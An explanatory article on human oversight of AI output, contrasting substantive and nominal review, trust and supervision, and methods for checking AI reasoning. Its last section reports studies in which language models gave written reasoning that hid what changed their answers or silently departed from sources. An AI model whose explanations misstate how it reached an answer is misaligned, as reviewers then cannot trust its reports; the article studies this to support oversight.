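# Real and nominal human review of AI-produced work, and how supervision differs from trust

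## What separates a real review from a nominal one?

In human review of AI-produced work, a person examines something an artificial intelligence (AI) system has made, such as a report, a diagnosis or a piece of software, and decides whether to use it. Researchers and lawmakers mostly discuss this under the broader term "human oversight", which also covers people who monitor a running system. Hospitals, banks and public offices rely on human review as a safeguard, and the European Union's AI Act requires a form of it for high-risk uses. A signature on a document is evidence that a review took place, but it is usually harder to establish whether the review could have ended in anything other than approval.

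In an invented case, a regional water company asks an AI system whether it can put off replacing a pumping station for five years. The system produces a 30-page report in favour of delay, and company rules require two approvals. Maria, who runs maintenance, opens the pump logs, recalculates the failure rate for two of the six pumps and looks up the inspection cited in the report. Everything matches, so she approves. Daniel, the finance director, reads the whole report with some care, finds it clear and well argued, and approves it too.

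The report happened to be correct, so both were right. But suppose the logs had covered only eight months and the AI system had treated the failures as a full year's, which would understate the failure rate by a third. Maria would have noticed the dates and sent the report back. Daniel would have signed it, because he never opened the logs and the prose would have read just as well with the wrong number.

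Maria's review was substantive because its verdict depended on whether the work was sound. She had the evidence, skill, time and authority to find a fault and act on it. Daniel's was nominal because it would have ended in approval whether or not the work was sound. Both definitions depend on what a reviewer would have done in a situation that never arose, so the company's files hold two identical approvals. Neither definition depends on effort or honesty, and Daniel may have spent longer on the report than Maria did. A review can also be substantive for one kind of fault and nominal for another. Had the error been in the discount rate, Daniel might have caught it and Maria might have missed it.

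The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) similarly distinguishes human involvement that improves decisions from a "merely procedural formality, or symbolic gesture".

### Catch rate and false-rejection rate

It is hard to determine what a reviewer would have done with a single report, but over many reports, two rates can describe the reviewer's behavior. The catch rate, *c*, is the share of faulty items the reviewer rejects or corrects. The false-rejection rate, *f*, is the share of sound items the reviewer rejects. A review is real to the extent that *c* exceeds *f*.

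Suppose 1,000 AI-drafted reports arrive and 100 of them are faulty. Three imaginary reviewers each go through the whole pile:

| Reviewer | Catch rate | False-rejection rate | Faulty reports rejected | Sound reports rejected | Faulty share of what passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signs everything | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 10% |
| Rejects one in five at random | 20% | 20% | 20 | 180 | 10% |
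| Checks the evidence | 70% | 5% | 70 | 45 | 3.4% |

The random reviewer does a good deal of rejecting and leaves the approved pile exactly as faulty as it was before. This holds for any reviewer whose two rates are equal. If *p* is the share of faulty items at the start, the odds that an approved item is faulty are

*p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *c*)/(1 − *f*).

When *c* = *f*, the second fraction equals 1, so approval leaves the odds unchanged. A rejection multiplies the starting odds by *c*/*f*, which is also 1, so neither verdict gives any information about the report.

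A manager who judged these reviewers only by override rate, the share of all items on which a reviewer departs from the AI's output, would rank them wrongly. The random reviewer overrides 20% of items, while the one who checks the evidence overrides only 11.5%. The catch rate alone is also misleading, since a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error.

The entry on signal detection theory in OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science, describes a memory test in which a person studies 25 faces, sees the same 25 again and says "yes, I saw that one" every time. The person scores 100%, but someone with total amnesia could get the same score by always saying yes. Only a test that mixes in new faces can separate memory from a habit of saying yes. For the same reason, a test of a reviewer has to include both faulty and sound items.

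Signal detection theory splits performance into how well a person can tell two kinds of item apart and how much evidence the person wants before giving a particular answer. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) apply this to people who look for errors in AI outputs, calling the first part "sensitivity" and the second "response bias".

The split shows a limit of the simple gap *c* − *f*. One of the encyclopedia's imaginary participants recognises 84% of the old faces and wrongly calls 16% of the new ones old, a gap of 68 points. Another recognises 98% of the old faces and wrongly calls 50% of the new ones old, a gap of 48 points. Under the theory's standard assumptions, the two have equally good memories, and the second is just more willing to say "old". The gap is therefore a poor way to rank two reviewers by skill. It still shows whether a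 review carries any information, because the theory's measure of discrimination is zero exactly when the two rates are equal.

A skilled reviewer can therefore also give a nearly empty review. Suppose a reviewer could tell sound reports from faulty ones as well as those two participants tell faces apart, but was so reluctant to object that they sent back only one sound report in 10,000. They would catch about 4 faulty reports in 100. More training would do little to help, because the problem is how sure the reviewer must be before objecting.

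### Four conditions for effective oversight

The two rates can show that a review is empty, but not why. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) look at the causes. They assume that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and identify four things a person must have to avert a harm. A person who lacks any one of them is ineffective. In each example below, Maria lacks one and has the other three.

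| Condition | What it requires | How it can fail alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Causal power | An available action that would change the outcome | Maria finds the error, but the board signed the contract last week. |
| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge of the situation to tell when and how to act | Maria gets the report without the pump logs. |
| Self-control | The ability to choose an action and carry it through | Maria is at the end of a double shift and can't keep her mind on the page. |
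| Fitting intentions | The will to do the job properly | Maria sees the error and lets it pass because her bonus depends on the delay. |

A reviewer's lack of causal power can be easy to overlook, because the reviewer may be expert and attentive. EDPS gives the example of Ofqual, the exams regulator that used an algorithm to standardise school grades in 2020. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group could not change how the regulator applied the algorithm. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for such cases, in which a person seems able to influence the result but cannot, as with a disconnected stop button.

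They also argue that the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. On this account, if Maria did not have the logs, she would not be morally responsible for missing the error, even though her name is on the approval. They warn against reading this as a legal rule, since the legal definition of responsibility varies by field.

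The four conditions come from conceptual analysis. They are matters of degree, and Sterz and colleagues leave open how much of each is enough in a given setting. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, reports that a week-long expert seminar in 2025 took up the same four. This is weaker support than independent agreement would be, because four of the six members of the working group that settled on them had co-written Sterz and colleagues' 2024 paper. In practice, the conditions help with diagnosis. If a reviewer's catch rate is no higher than the false-rejection rate, one of the four is probably missing, and the remedy depends on which, since a missing log and a bad incentive need different fixes.

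### Outputs, running systems and actions

Maria reviewed a single finished output, with time to look things up and the power to send it back. The water company might also let an AI system set its pump speeds around the clock while an operator watches a dashboard. Nobody approves the settings, and the system keeps running unless the operator takes over. Or the company might order spare parts through an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, and have it pause before each purchase so a manager can confirm. That manager judges a description of a purchase that hasn't happened yet.

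Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call a required approval a "gate" and a monitoring role a "switch". They differ in what happens when the reviewer does nothing. If a manager who must approve a purchase falls asleep, the purchase is blocked, whereas everything goes through if an operator who is only monitoring falls asleep. The two can still look similar, since "the computer acts if the human approves" is one step from "the human has a limited time to veto" on a well-known scale of automation.

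Baum and Laux argue that the gate need not give more control. A person who clicks "approve" on everything is a necessary cause of every output and prevents none of them. An operator who watches attentively all night and touches nothing causes none of the outputs, but still does the job, because the operator would have intervened if an output had been defective. Baum and Laux conclude that oversight belongs to the corrective role, and that someone at a gate who also examines what comes through is filling two roles. Even without their vocabulary, the argument fits the case of Maria and Daniel, who both stood at a gate, so the gate does not explain the difference between them.

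A review's timing matters only because the reviewer must be able to act before the output takes effect. A report that sits unused for a week can be corrected at any point in that week, but an operator who checks a pump command an hour after it ran can only improve the next one.

A reviewer's position also affects which faults they can catch. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a low-level error in its execution. A manager who confirms "order two seals for pump 4" will not see a wrong part number if the confirmation screen leaves it out. Other faults appear only across many outputs. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes correcting individual outputs in real time from "systemic" oversight, which looks at patterns over days or weeks, and from a compliance layer that enforces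 legal and contractual duties. Unfair treatment of a group across thousands of decisions may be invisible in any one of them, so even someone who reviewed each output perfectly could miss it.

### From scores to whole documents

Much of the thinking about oversight developed around systems with small outputs, such as a risk score that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. A judge who receives the score also has the case file, the hearing and legal training, and can form their own view to compare with it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the usual models of oversight all assume this arrangement, in which a person receives the output of a classifier, a system that sorts cases into categories.

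AI now often produces the entire argument of a piece of work. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) contrasts AI assistants with the tools that examiners have allowed in tests. Someone using a calculator must still decide what to compute, and someone using a book must still apply the facts in it, but an AI assistant can often do the whole task. A candidate who pastes in the question and submits the reply may score as well as a skilled user. Likewise, an employee can hand in a complete and competent-looking report without having formed any view of its subject, and the reviewer may not have formed one either.

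That removes what the judge had to compare the score with. Michael Hallsworth, who writes on behavioural science, describes the task in *Who wants to be the human in the loop?* as evaluating an output that one did not create and whose reasoning one cannot inspect. He observes that the handloom weavers who ended up watching power looms kept their eye for good cloth. Generative AI, by contrast, takes over the judging itself, such as reading the X-ray or drafting the legal argument.

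A document also has far more places for a fault than a score does. If a report makes 200 factual claims and each has a 99.5% chance of being right, independently of the rest, the chance that all of them are right is about 37%. Yet a reviewer gives one verdict on the whole report. The quality of the writing used to be some evidence of the care behind it, but it is now a poor guide. In *LAAF*, a review of research on accountability for language models, Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) observe that a database returns nothing when it has no matching record, while a language model returns an answer even when it lacks the knowledge to give one. The models do hedge and sometimes decline to answer, but how an answer sounds is not a reliable sign of whether anything supports it.

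These features make it easier to fall into automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output in place of one's own search for evidence. Sterz and colleagues take their definition from earlier psychology, where the output serves "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The bias lies in how a person reaches a verdict, so someone can show it even while approving correct work. It is most likely with systems that perform well, because people can then reasonably turn their attention elsewhere. A long run without bad consequences can also lead to what psychologists call "learned carelessness". According to EDPS, if a person accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect an automated one.

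Automation bias is only one route to nominal review. The advisers to Ofqual could have distrusted the algorithm completely and changed nothing.

Whether a review is real matters more now that doctors, bankers, teachers and civil servants receive fluent AI drafts, and the standard answer to the risk of error is that a person will check them. Much of that checking falls to ordinary users. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) notes that chatbot providers advise people to verify important information, and that AI agents ask their own users for approval as they work, so the person who wants the job finished is also its overseer. Chaturvedi and colleagues reviewed 122 studies and found that authors commonly invoked human oversight without stating who reviews, on what evidence, and with what authority to overrule. The EDPS warns that both the organisations using these systems and the people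 affected by them may assume that the human operator will catch whatever goes wrong. If the water company's board had dropped its own check of the figures because Daniel was going to read the report, the company would have been worse protected than with no review at all.

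## How does supervising a system differ from trusting it?

Daniel might say that he never opened the pump logs because he trusts the AI system, and the board might say that it dropped its own check because it trusts Daniel. In daily life, trust is often a good reason not to check, because nobody has time to check everything they depend on. But people use the word "trust" for several different relations, and some leave a reviewer far more room to check than others. Since the 1980s, philosophers have tried to distinguish these relations, mostly with human relationships in mind.

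### Reliance and trust

According to the philosopher Richard Holton, to rely on something is to plan on it and "work around the supposition that it will" happen. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* points out, a person can do this while having doubts. A hiker with no other way across a river relies on a rotten footbridge while half expecting it to break. Once the water company puts off replacing the pumping station because of the AI system's report, it is relying on that report, whatever its staff think of the system.

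Most philosophers hold that trust is reliance plus something else. In her 1986 essay "Trust and Antitrust," which set the terms of the modern debate, Annette Baier looked for the difference in how people react when things go wrong. C. Thi Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, illustrates the idea with a lecturer who uses a colleague's daily 11:55 walk past the door as the signal to leave for class. If the colleague doesn't appear, the lecturer may be disappointed but has no grounds for complaint. If the colleague had promised to knock and didn't, the lecturer could feel betrayed, because only then would the lecturer have been trusting the colleague as well as relying on them.

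Baier thought trust was reliance plus an expectation of goodwill. That seems too narrow, since a patient can trust a doctor's professionalism without thinking the doctor likes them. It also seems too broad, since a con artist relies on a victim's goodwill without trusting the victim. Katherine Hawley proposed commitment instead of goodwill. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, an article in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, recounts her example of a worker who regularly brings too much lunch and a colleague who eats the leftovers. The colleague relies on the lunch but has no right to it. If the two start planning their lunches together, a day without food begins to look like a breach of trust.

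On Hawley's account, the board clearly trusted Daniel. By signing, he committed himself to having reviewed the report, and the board could fairly feel betrayed to learn that he hadn't looked at the evidence. It is less clear that the AI system committed itself to anything.

### Whether anyone can trust an AI system

If trust requires goodwill or commitment, it seems we can trust only someone capable of them. Karen Jones wrote in 1996 that people can rely on machinery but can trust only agents, "natural or artificial", which leaves open the possibility of trusting some future machine. *Healthy distrust in AI systems* (Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues, 2025) describes a stricter view, that talk of trusting an AI system is a category mistake because trust belongs to a social practice in which people recognise one another as persons. On this view, it makes little sense to feel betrayed by a car.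 Some critics add that the phrase "trustworthy AI" is a marketing ploy. Sanford Goldberg suggests that anger at a broken phone is really anger at the company that made it, which would account for the feeling of betrayal without blaming the machine.

Nguyen disagrees with the assumption behind all of this, that only an agent can be trusted. Climbers talk of trusting a rope, and earthquake survivors talk of the ground betraying them. A climber deciding whether to trust an old rope considers what that rope has been through, and the manufacturer's intentions hardly matter. Nguyen proposes that one form of trust is an unquestioning attitude, which involves two dispositions. A climber who trusts a rope accepts without pause that it will hold, and tends to deflect doubts about that acceptance unless they are fairly serious.

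Nguyen supports the distinction with a personal story. After another driver swerved across a country road and hit his car head-on, he relied on other drivers as much as before and would have given the same estimate of how considerate the average driver was. But he could no longer stop questioning them, and he worried about them whenever he drove.

Some philosophers hear "betrayed by the ground" as a metaphor. Nguyen replies that even if it is, people use it to describe something more than ordinary reliance, and he doesn't claim that his account should replace the others. In reviewing AI work, the attitude matters more than the word for it, because someone can stop questioning an AI system whether or not the system has the sort of mind that could betray them.

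The account also explains how people can often doubt a source in general and still trust it in each particular case. Nguyen imagines Esi, a researcher who studies how unreliable memory is and accepts that her own is unreliable too. She still acts on what she remembers about breakfast and her doctor's appointment without questioning it. Daniel could likewise attend a training course on AI errors, agree with every slide, and then sign the next report without reading it.

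### The conflict between monitoring and trust

If trusting means not questioning, then checking seems to be the opposite of trust. Philosophers have defended strong and moderate versions of this idea. In the strong version, a person who monitors how someone performs a task is not trusting them with it during that time. The usual example is parents who watch their babysitter through a hidden camera. In the moderate version, monitoring erodes trust, though the two may coexist for a while.

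Nguyen's account supports the strong claim, because it treats trust as lowering the barrier of "monitoring, challenging, checking, and questioning". Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone reach a similar conclusion differently, arguing that trust is opposed to control and that monitoring is a way of exercising control. Russell Hardin's reasoning better supports the moderate claim. He argues that trusting people means giving them discretion and accepting that they might abuse it, and that monitoring removes this vulnerability. Baier expressed the worry by calling trust "a fragile plant" that might not survive an inspection of its roots, even healthy ones.

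Not every precaution counts as monitoring. A parent who lends a teenager the car can buy extra insurance and still trust them, but not if the parent also follows in a second car. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests this is because insurance limits the damage if things go wrong, while following the car is an attempt to stop them going wrong. Only following the car resembles review. If the water company insured itself against a bad report without anyone opening the logs, the report would be just as likely to be bad.

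A more recent reply disputes the moderate claim, starting with accidental monitoring. If someone asks a reliable relative to do a job and then can't help seeing them do it, the relationship doesn't suffer. So the moderate claim applies, at most, to monitoring done to reduce a risk.

Even that version faces counterexamples from couples therapy. After an affair, a promise to be faithful carries little weight because the person making it has just been caught lying. Therapists therefore often support a period of monitoring in which the unfaithful partner gives open access to their phone and computer, keeps receipts, and answers questions about where they are going and with whom. The betrayed partner is trying to reduce a risk, but the checks also provide evidence that can help rebuild trust. Therapists also recommend a time limit so that one partner doesn't end up policing the other permanently.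 The gradual loosening of the checks is sometimes called "lengthening the string".

People are also supervised when nobody has done anything wrong. An experienced colleague might still supervise a new intelligence officer with an excellent record at first, because lives depend on the job.

These cases do less damage to the strong claim. Trust may disappear after the affair, and monitoring may help it return, but only once the monitoring stops. It is at least as natural to think that the partner who stays and checks the receipts seems to be both trusting and monitoring, since a partner with no trust left would probably have gone. If trust comes in degrees, which Nguyen also accepts, the strong claim needs softening to something like the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's suggestion that, past some threshold, more monitoring means less trust.

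The evidence from therapy is mainly clinical advice and case studies. It is good evidence that monitoring can help couples rebuild trust, but weaker evidence that they can't rebuild it without monitoring. The comparison with AI also fails in two ways. A pump-scheduling system has no feelings to hurt, so an engineer can check its figures without causing whatever part of the erosion of trust comes from hurt feelings. And gradually relaxing the monitoring makes sense only while the partner stays the same. Nguyen points out that the basic workings of a service such as Google Search can change without its users knowing. A provider can also change a language model this way, and three years of good reports from the old version are then weaker evidence about the new one.

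### What a supervisor keeps

Supervision is an arrangement, while trust and distrust are attitudes. A supervisor keeps four things:

- **Evidence:** access to the logs and sources themselves, and not just to the system's summary of them.
- **Authority:** the power to change or stop the result.
- **Duty:** an obligation to use the evidence and the authority, including on days when nothing seems wrong.
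- **Answerability:** having to explain afterwards what was looked at and why it was enough.

None of these depends on how confident the supervisor feels. Suppose Maria has worked with the AI system for three years without finding a serious error, and no longer worries about it. Company rules still require her to recalculate the failure rate for two pumps on every report, so she does. She may still trust the system on Nguyen's account, because she is following a rule and has no inclination to doubt it. On the strong claim, she stops trusting it while she has the logs open. The board doesn't need to decide which view is right, because she will see that the logs cover only eight months either way.

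People can distrust a system without supervising it. Paaßen and colleagues note that workplace rules may force people to follow results they distrust. A benefits clerk who thinks the eligibility tool is often wrong but can't override it isn't supervising it. A software developer could likewise say in a survey that AI-written code is unreliable, then merge some of it unread to meet a deadline. A survey that asks only about trust therefore can't show how much checking people do.

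Some distrust seems useful. Paaßen and colleagues argue that overseers must at least anticipate that a system could fail, or they would never intervene. The researchers also reject the idea that trust and distrust are two ends of one scale. A radiologist might appropriately trust a system on the kinds of scan its developers trained it for and distrust it on any other kind.

But suspicion has drawbacks too. In experiments reviewed by Paaßen and colleagues, people in a distrustful frame of mind did better than trusting ones in unusual situations, where routine strategies fail. The psychologist Ruth Mayo warns, however, that distrust also leads people to disbelieve correct information. A reviewer who became more suspicious could therefore catch more errors but also reject more correct work. Mayo suggests aiming for accuracy instead, by pausing before either accepting or rejecting a claim, but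 adds that this helps only people who already know something about the subject. Even if Daniel became more sceptical, he would still need to learn how to read a pump log.

### When a sensible reviewer stops checking

Nguyen defends the unquestioning attitude as a reasonable policy for people with limited attention. Checking takes time, and someone who questioned every step would get little done. But when a reviewer saves time by not checking, someone else often suffers from the faults they miss.

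Suppose a check costs the reviewer £20 in time and catches 80% of faults, and 1% of items are faulty. A fault that gets through costs the reviewer £1,000. It costs everyone together, including the reviewer, £5,000. The expected gain from checking one item is then:

- for the reviewer, 0.01 × 0.80 × £1,000 = £8
- for everyone together, 0.01 × 0.80 × £5,000 = £40

Checking would cost £20 and save the reviewer £8, but it would save everyone together £40. A reviewer who considers only their own costs and savings therefore stops checking, even though the group as a whole would want the checks to continue.

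More generally, a check is worth its price *k* when *p* × *c* × *L* > *k*, where *p* is the share of faulty items, *c* is the catch rate and *L* is the loss from a missed fault. With these numbers, checking is worthwhile for the reviewer only while more than 2.5% of items are faulty, but it is worthwhile for everyone together down to 0.5%. If a system's fault rate falls steadily from 4% to 1%, the reviewer checks willingly at first, stops at 2.5%, and from then on lets through faults that were worth catching. This can happen even if the reviewer has no automation bias, isn't lazy and has every figure right.

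The calculation leaves out false alarms. If the reviewer also rejects 5% of sound items, at a cost of £100 each, the gain per item falls by about £5, and the gain to everyone still exceeds the cost of the check. A check that caught only 40% of faults would be harder to defend, because the gain to everyone would fall to £20, which is what the check costs before counting false alarms.

In practice, the reviewer isn't told the fault rate, and much of what people know about it comes from checking. If the true rate were 0.5%, each check would have a 0.4% chance of finding a fault, and about 750 checks in a row would still come up clean one time in twenty. So a company that wanted that much assurance that the rate had fallen below 0.5% would need about 750 clean checks in a row. The reviewer, who cares only whether the rate is below 2.5%, would need only about 150 for the same assurance. Both figures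 assume that the rate doesn't change, so the count might have to restart with a new version of the model.

A company could close the gap by making the reviewer bear more of the loss (£2,500 per missed fault would be enough here) or by paying at least £12 towards each check. It could also set the rate of checking by rule, as is normal in supervision, using the £40 figure instead of letting each reviewer decide when checking has become a waste of time.

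The idea that trust means accepting vulnerability also looks odd in the model, because when the reviewer stops checking, £4,000 of the £5,000 loss falls on other people, who accepted nothing. Paaßen and colleagues make a similar point using the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's distinction between a risk, which comes with a person's own decision, and a danger, which comes from outside. People who choose to use an AI system take a risk, while those on the receiving end of its decisions face a danger. Daniel can accept vulnerability for himself, but if the pumps fail, the water company's customers will have no water.

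### Building distrust into the institution

Rules about checking depend on people to follow them, and those people can be tired, badly trained or keen to please. Laux (2023) starts from this problem in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*. The distrust in the title is mainly of the human overseers, who may lack competence or have bad incentives. Laux borrows the idea from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who saw a paradox in democracy. Elections, courts and limited terms all assume that officials may misbehave, and this is partly why citizens can trust officials. Laux adapts Sztompka's list into six principles for overseeing AI.

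| Principle | What it asks for | A difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Justification | Written reasons for using the system, with evidence that its overseers can do their job | It is hard to agree on what counts as success when the goal is fairness |
| Periodical mandates | Rotation of auditors, so that they don't depend on pleasing one client | Auditors lose experience each time they move |
| Collective decisions | More than one person deciding, in case one is biased or corrupt | Groups can polarise or amplify their members' errors |
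| Limited competence of institutions | Several oversight bodies with bounded powers, able to check one another | Power may pass to a body with less expertise |
| Justiciability and accountability | Ways for affected people to complain, appeal or claim damages | People need to know how the oversight worked before they can challenge it |
| Transparency | Public information on whether human involvement is real, how well overseers perform and what AI they use themselves | Lay people have to be able to understand it |

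("Competence" in the fourth row means legal powers, not skill.)

Some of the principles conflict. Rotation protects auditors from capture by the companies they audit, but justification requires skilled auditors, and skill takes time to develop. Laux suggests rotating auditors while requiring a minimum level of skill.

The water company already follows one of the six, at least on paper, because it requires two approvals. Laux argues that a second person may make corruption harder, but that two people are almost always too few to judge better as a group than individually, and recommends a third where better judgement is the aim. But a third approver who read the report the way Daniel did would add nothing. The company would do better to give Daniel the logs, or to find an approver who could use them.

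Laux wrote with public institutions in mind and derived the principles from democratic theory, without testing them on working overseers. Laux expects them to help more reliably with bad incentives than with lack of skill. They have an advantage over the hidden camera, because if every auditor rotates after a few years, no individual auditor has reason to take it as an accusation.

### The regress objection

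Maria checked the AI system's report against the pump logs. But she assumed that the sensors had counted the failures properly, that the clock had recorded the right dates and that her spreadsheet had calculated correctly. She also trusted the colleague who had written up the inspection. If she had checked those, she would have had to rely on something else. So it can seem that supervision just moves trust from one place to another, and that Maria differed from Daniel only in what she trusted.

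The observation behind the objection is correct. Nguyen describes reliance on what others say as "fractally iterated". A patient relies on a doctor, who relies on a journal article by researchers who relied on statisticians and on the engineers who built their instruments. Paaßen and colleagues argue that even someone who distrusts a result has to trust something, if only the experience that makes the result look wrong. They draw on Ludwig Wittgenstein, who held that people can doubt anything but not everything at once.

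Some sources are better to trust than others. Suppose the AI system misstates a pump's failures in 1 report out of 100, and the log is wrong in 1 case out of 200. If these errors are independent, the report and the log are both wrong in only 1 case out of 20,000. Maria still relies on the log when she checks the report against it, but she would now miss an error in the report only if the log were wrong too. If the AI system had also compiled the log from raw sensor readings, a single mistake could make both wrong, and they might still agree.

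A supervisor also doesn't have to doubt everything at once. Maria can rely on the sensors while she checks the report, and another engineer can test the sensors next month. Each part can be questioned at some point by someone able to check it. Daniel had no such arrangement for the report he signed. He could have trusted the sensors as much as Maria did and still missed the eight months, because he never used their data.

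The objection is stronger when the reviewer has no independent knowledge to rely on. Paaßen and colleagues argue that healthy distrust requires some relation to the subject other than through the AI system, such as experience making the diagnosis that the system now makes, and that many people have no way to acquire one. A hospital that replaced its experienced radiologists with newcomers who had only read scans alongside the AI system could keep all its review procedures. The newcomers would have the scans and the authority to object, but much of what they knew about reading scans would have come from the system they were checking.

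## How can a reviewer validate reasoning they did not produce?

Few people who approve a piece of work have followed all the reasoning behind it. A surgeon acts on a laboratory result without repeating the test, and a minister signs a flood plan without rerunning the model. The philosopher John Hardwig defended this kind of dependence in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). He argued that people can have good reasons to believe something just by having good reasons to think that someone else has good reasons to believe it. The paper opens with a list of things Hardwig believed without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. He thought that someone who insisted on working everything out alone would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs.

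He also called this dependence blind, because the layperson has no evidence for the claim itself. That seems too strict. If a patient has good reason to think that a cardiologist read the scan properly, that is some evidence that the diagnosis is right. Either way, the patient's belief is only as well supported as the patient's reasons for relying on the cardiologist.

If Daniel had known that Maria recalculated the failure rates, then on Hardwig's account he could have known they were right without opening a log. But his signature would have added nothing, because he would also have missed any error that Maria missed. So a person can know that a conclusion is right and still be useless as a check on it.

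The chain of reasons also has to end with someone who has looked at the evidence. If an AI system wrote the analysis and nobody examined it, the chain ends at the system. It is unclear whether a language model can have reasons in Hardwig's sense, but it would be enough for a reviewer to have good evidence that the system usually gets this kind of question right, or to check this particular answer.

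### Six ways to check an answer

In the faulty version of the water company's report, the AI system might have treated 12 pump failures logged over eight months as a full year's. The report would then give a rate of 12 failures a year, when the true rate is 18.

Maria used reperformance, a method with formal rules in auditing, which means redoing all or part of the work and comparing the results. She recalculated two of the six pumps, and because the mistake affected all six, any one of them would have exposed it. If the system had misread only one pump's log, a random choice of two pumps would have included that pump only one time in three. Redoing everything would find that error but could take as long as the original analysis. Reperformance can also reveal what a report leaves out, since the reviewer's own version may contain it. It misses any error that both versions share, so if Maria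 asks the same AI system to try again, getting the same answer is weak evidence that the answer is right.

A reviewer can also ask a different AI system, which takes little effort. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026), a study of 153 Reddit posts about AI legal advice, found that a minority of users compared answers from several models. Most of the posts mentioned no check, though some users may have checked without saying so.

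A reviewer can also trace claims to their sources, checking whether each source exists, contains the quoted passage and supports the claim. Checking support usually takes longest, because it requires reading the source, and it is also hard for software. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) planted false citations in 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs and tested automated checkers on them. The best system scored 68.8% on F1, a measure that combines the share of planted faults found with the share of alarms that were correct. All the systems had most trouble with misrepresented content, where a real case doesn't say what the brief claims. Tracing can't reveal a source that the report should have included but didn't.

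A reviewer can sometimes test the output against the world without understanding the reasoning. A programmer can run the code, and Maria can send an engineer to look at a pump. But a test covers only what somebody thought to test. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) describes a 2025 study that used programming tasks because automated tests could score them. The study found that code that passed was often still unfit for use. Some conclusions also cannot be tested until it is too late. Maria can test what the report says about the pumps' current condition, but she would have to wait five years to find out whether they last that long.

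In mathematics, a computer can check every step of a proof written in a formal language. *Closing the Loop* (2026) proposes something similar for law, in which a language model produces arguments and a deterministic program rejects any that fail. It also acknowledges that legal questions often have several reasonable interpretations. A program can check that an argument follows from one reading of a statute, but someone still has to choose the reading.

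Reviewers can also form their own estimate before they see the answer. Maria might write down that she expects about 17 failures a year, judging from how often she has sent out a repair crew. When she reads "12", she has a reason to look further. If she had read the report first, the 12 might have pulled her guess towards it. The method takes minutes and can catch omissions as well as wrong numbers, but it finds only errors larger than the reviewer's uncertainty. If Maria's guess could be out by half in either direction, 12 would not look odd. A reviewer with no experience of pumps would have no basis for an estimate.

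A reviewer can also save time by checking only the steps on which the conclusion depends. Suppose delaying the new station saves £90,000 a year, each failure of the old one costs £6,000, and the delay requires £2,000 a year of extra inspections. At 12 failures a year, the company gains £16,000 a year by waiting. At 15 it loses money, and at the true rate of 18 it loses £20,000 a year. The inspection cost could be five times too low without changing the recommendation, so checking the failure logs is a far better use of an hour than checking the price of inspections. However, this approach covers only the steps listed in the report. If the AI system never considered flooding, varying every number in the report will not reveal the omission. The approach can also miss several small errors that add up to a large one.

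Finally, a reviewer can use the system's track record. If engineers had carefully checked 200 earlier reports and found faults in two, Maria would have a good idea of how likely the next one was to be faulty before she opened it, but she still wouldn't know whether it was. A track record also depends on people having checked the earlier reports in other ways, and it applies to the kind of task and the version of the system that they checked.

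For many uses, nobody has built such a record. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) examined the rules and guidance on AI in New York's courts, which expect lawyers to understand each tool's "capabilities and limitations". That requires knowing how often a tool fails at a given task, how badly, and how likely someone is to notice. Williams found no body of evidence that covers all three. One study found that commercial legal research tools gave incorrect or unsupported answers 17% to 33% of the time, but such studies cover particular tools at one point in time and don't grade how serious the errors were.

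Williams also argues, too strongly, that statistical methods don't apply to generated documents, because each is a particular piece of writing and not a sample from a fixed population. Lawyers could grade 300 AI-drafted motions of the same type and calculate an error rate, and Williams himself calls for shared error metrics in his research agenda. But lawyers couldn't use that rate to determine whether another motion is sound.

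### The model's own explanation

Many AI systems write out a chain of thought, a step-by-step explanation that comes before the answer. This explanation may not record how the model reached its answer, so reading it may not validate the reasoning, even if it looks easier to a busy reviewer than any of the six methods. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) defines one form of this mismatch, "post-hoc rationalization", in which a model arrives at an answer first and then generates reasoning to explain it.

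To test whether a model's explanation leaves out something that changed its answer, researchers can add a hint to the question, such as a suggestion that the answer is B, and check whether the model switches to B without mentioning the hint. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites experiments from 2023 and 2025 in which language models frequently did this. It also cites 2026 work on "performative" reasoning, in which a model keeps writing steps long after it has settled on its answer.

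Another test is to remove written steps and see whether the answer changes. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) applied step-by-step tests to 16 models. In most general-purpose models, fewer than 18% of the steps were necessary to the answer. The results for models trained to reason were mixed. For OpenAI's o4-mini, between 74% and 88% of steps were necessary on five of six tasks, but only 24% were necessary on a set of medical questions. Some of the low scores may reflect easy tasks. If a model can tell at once that a film review is positive, removing a written step won't change its answer.

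A result in *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) is more worrying for reviewers of summaries. The researchers gave models source documents to follow and classified the models' written reasoning. With sources labelled "opposing", a Claude model argued in 65% of its reasoning that the source was misinformation and then departed from it. The figure was 97% on safety and social topics. GPT-4o more often discussed the document's structure and departed from its content without saying so. The researchers point out that Claude's reasoning looks responsible to a reader who hasn't seen the original instruction. A reviewer would have to open the document to know what it contains.

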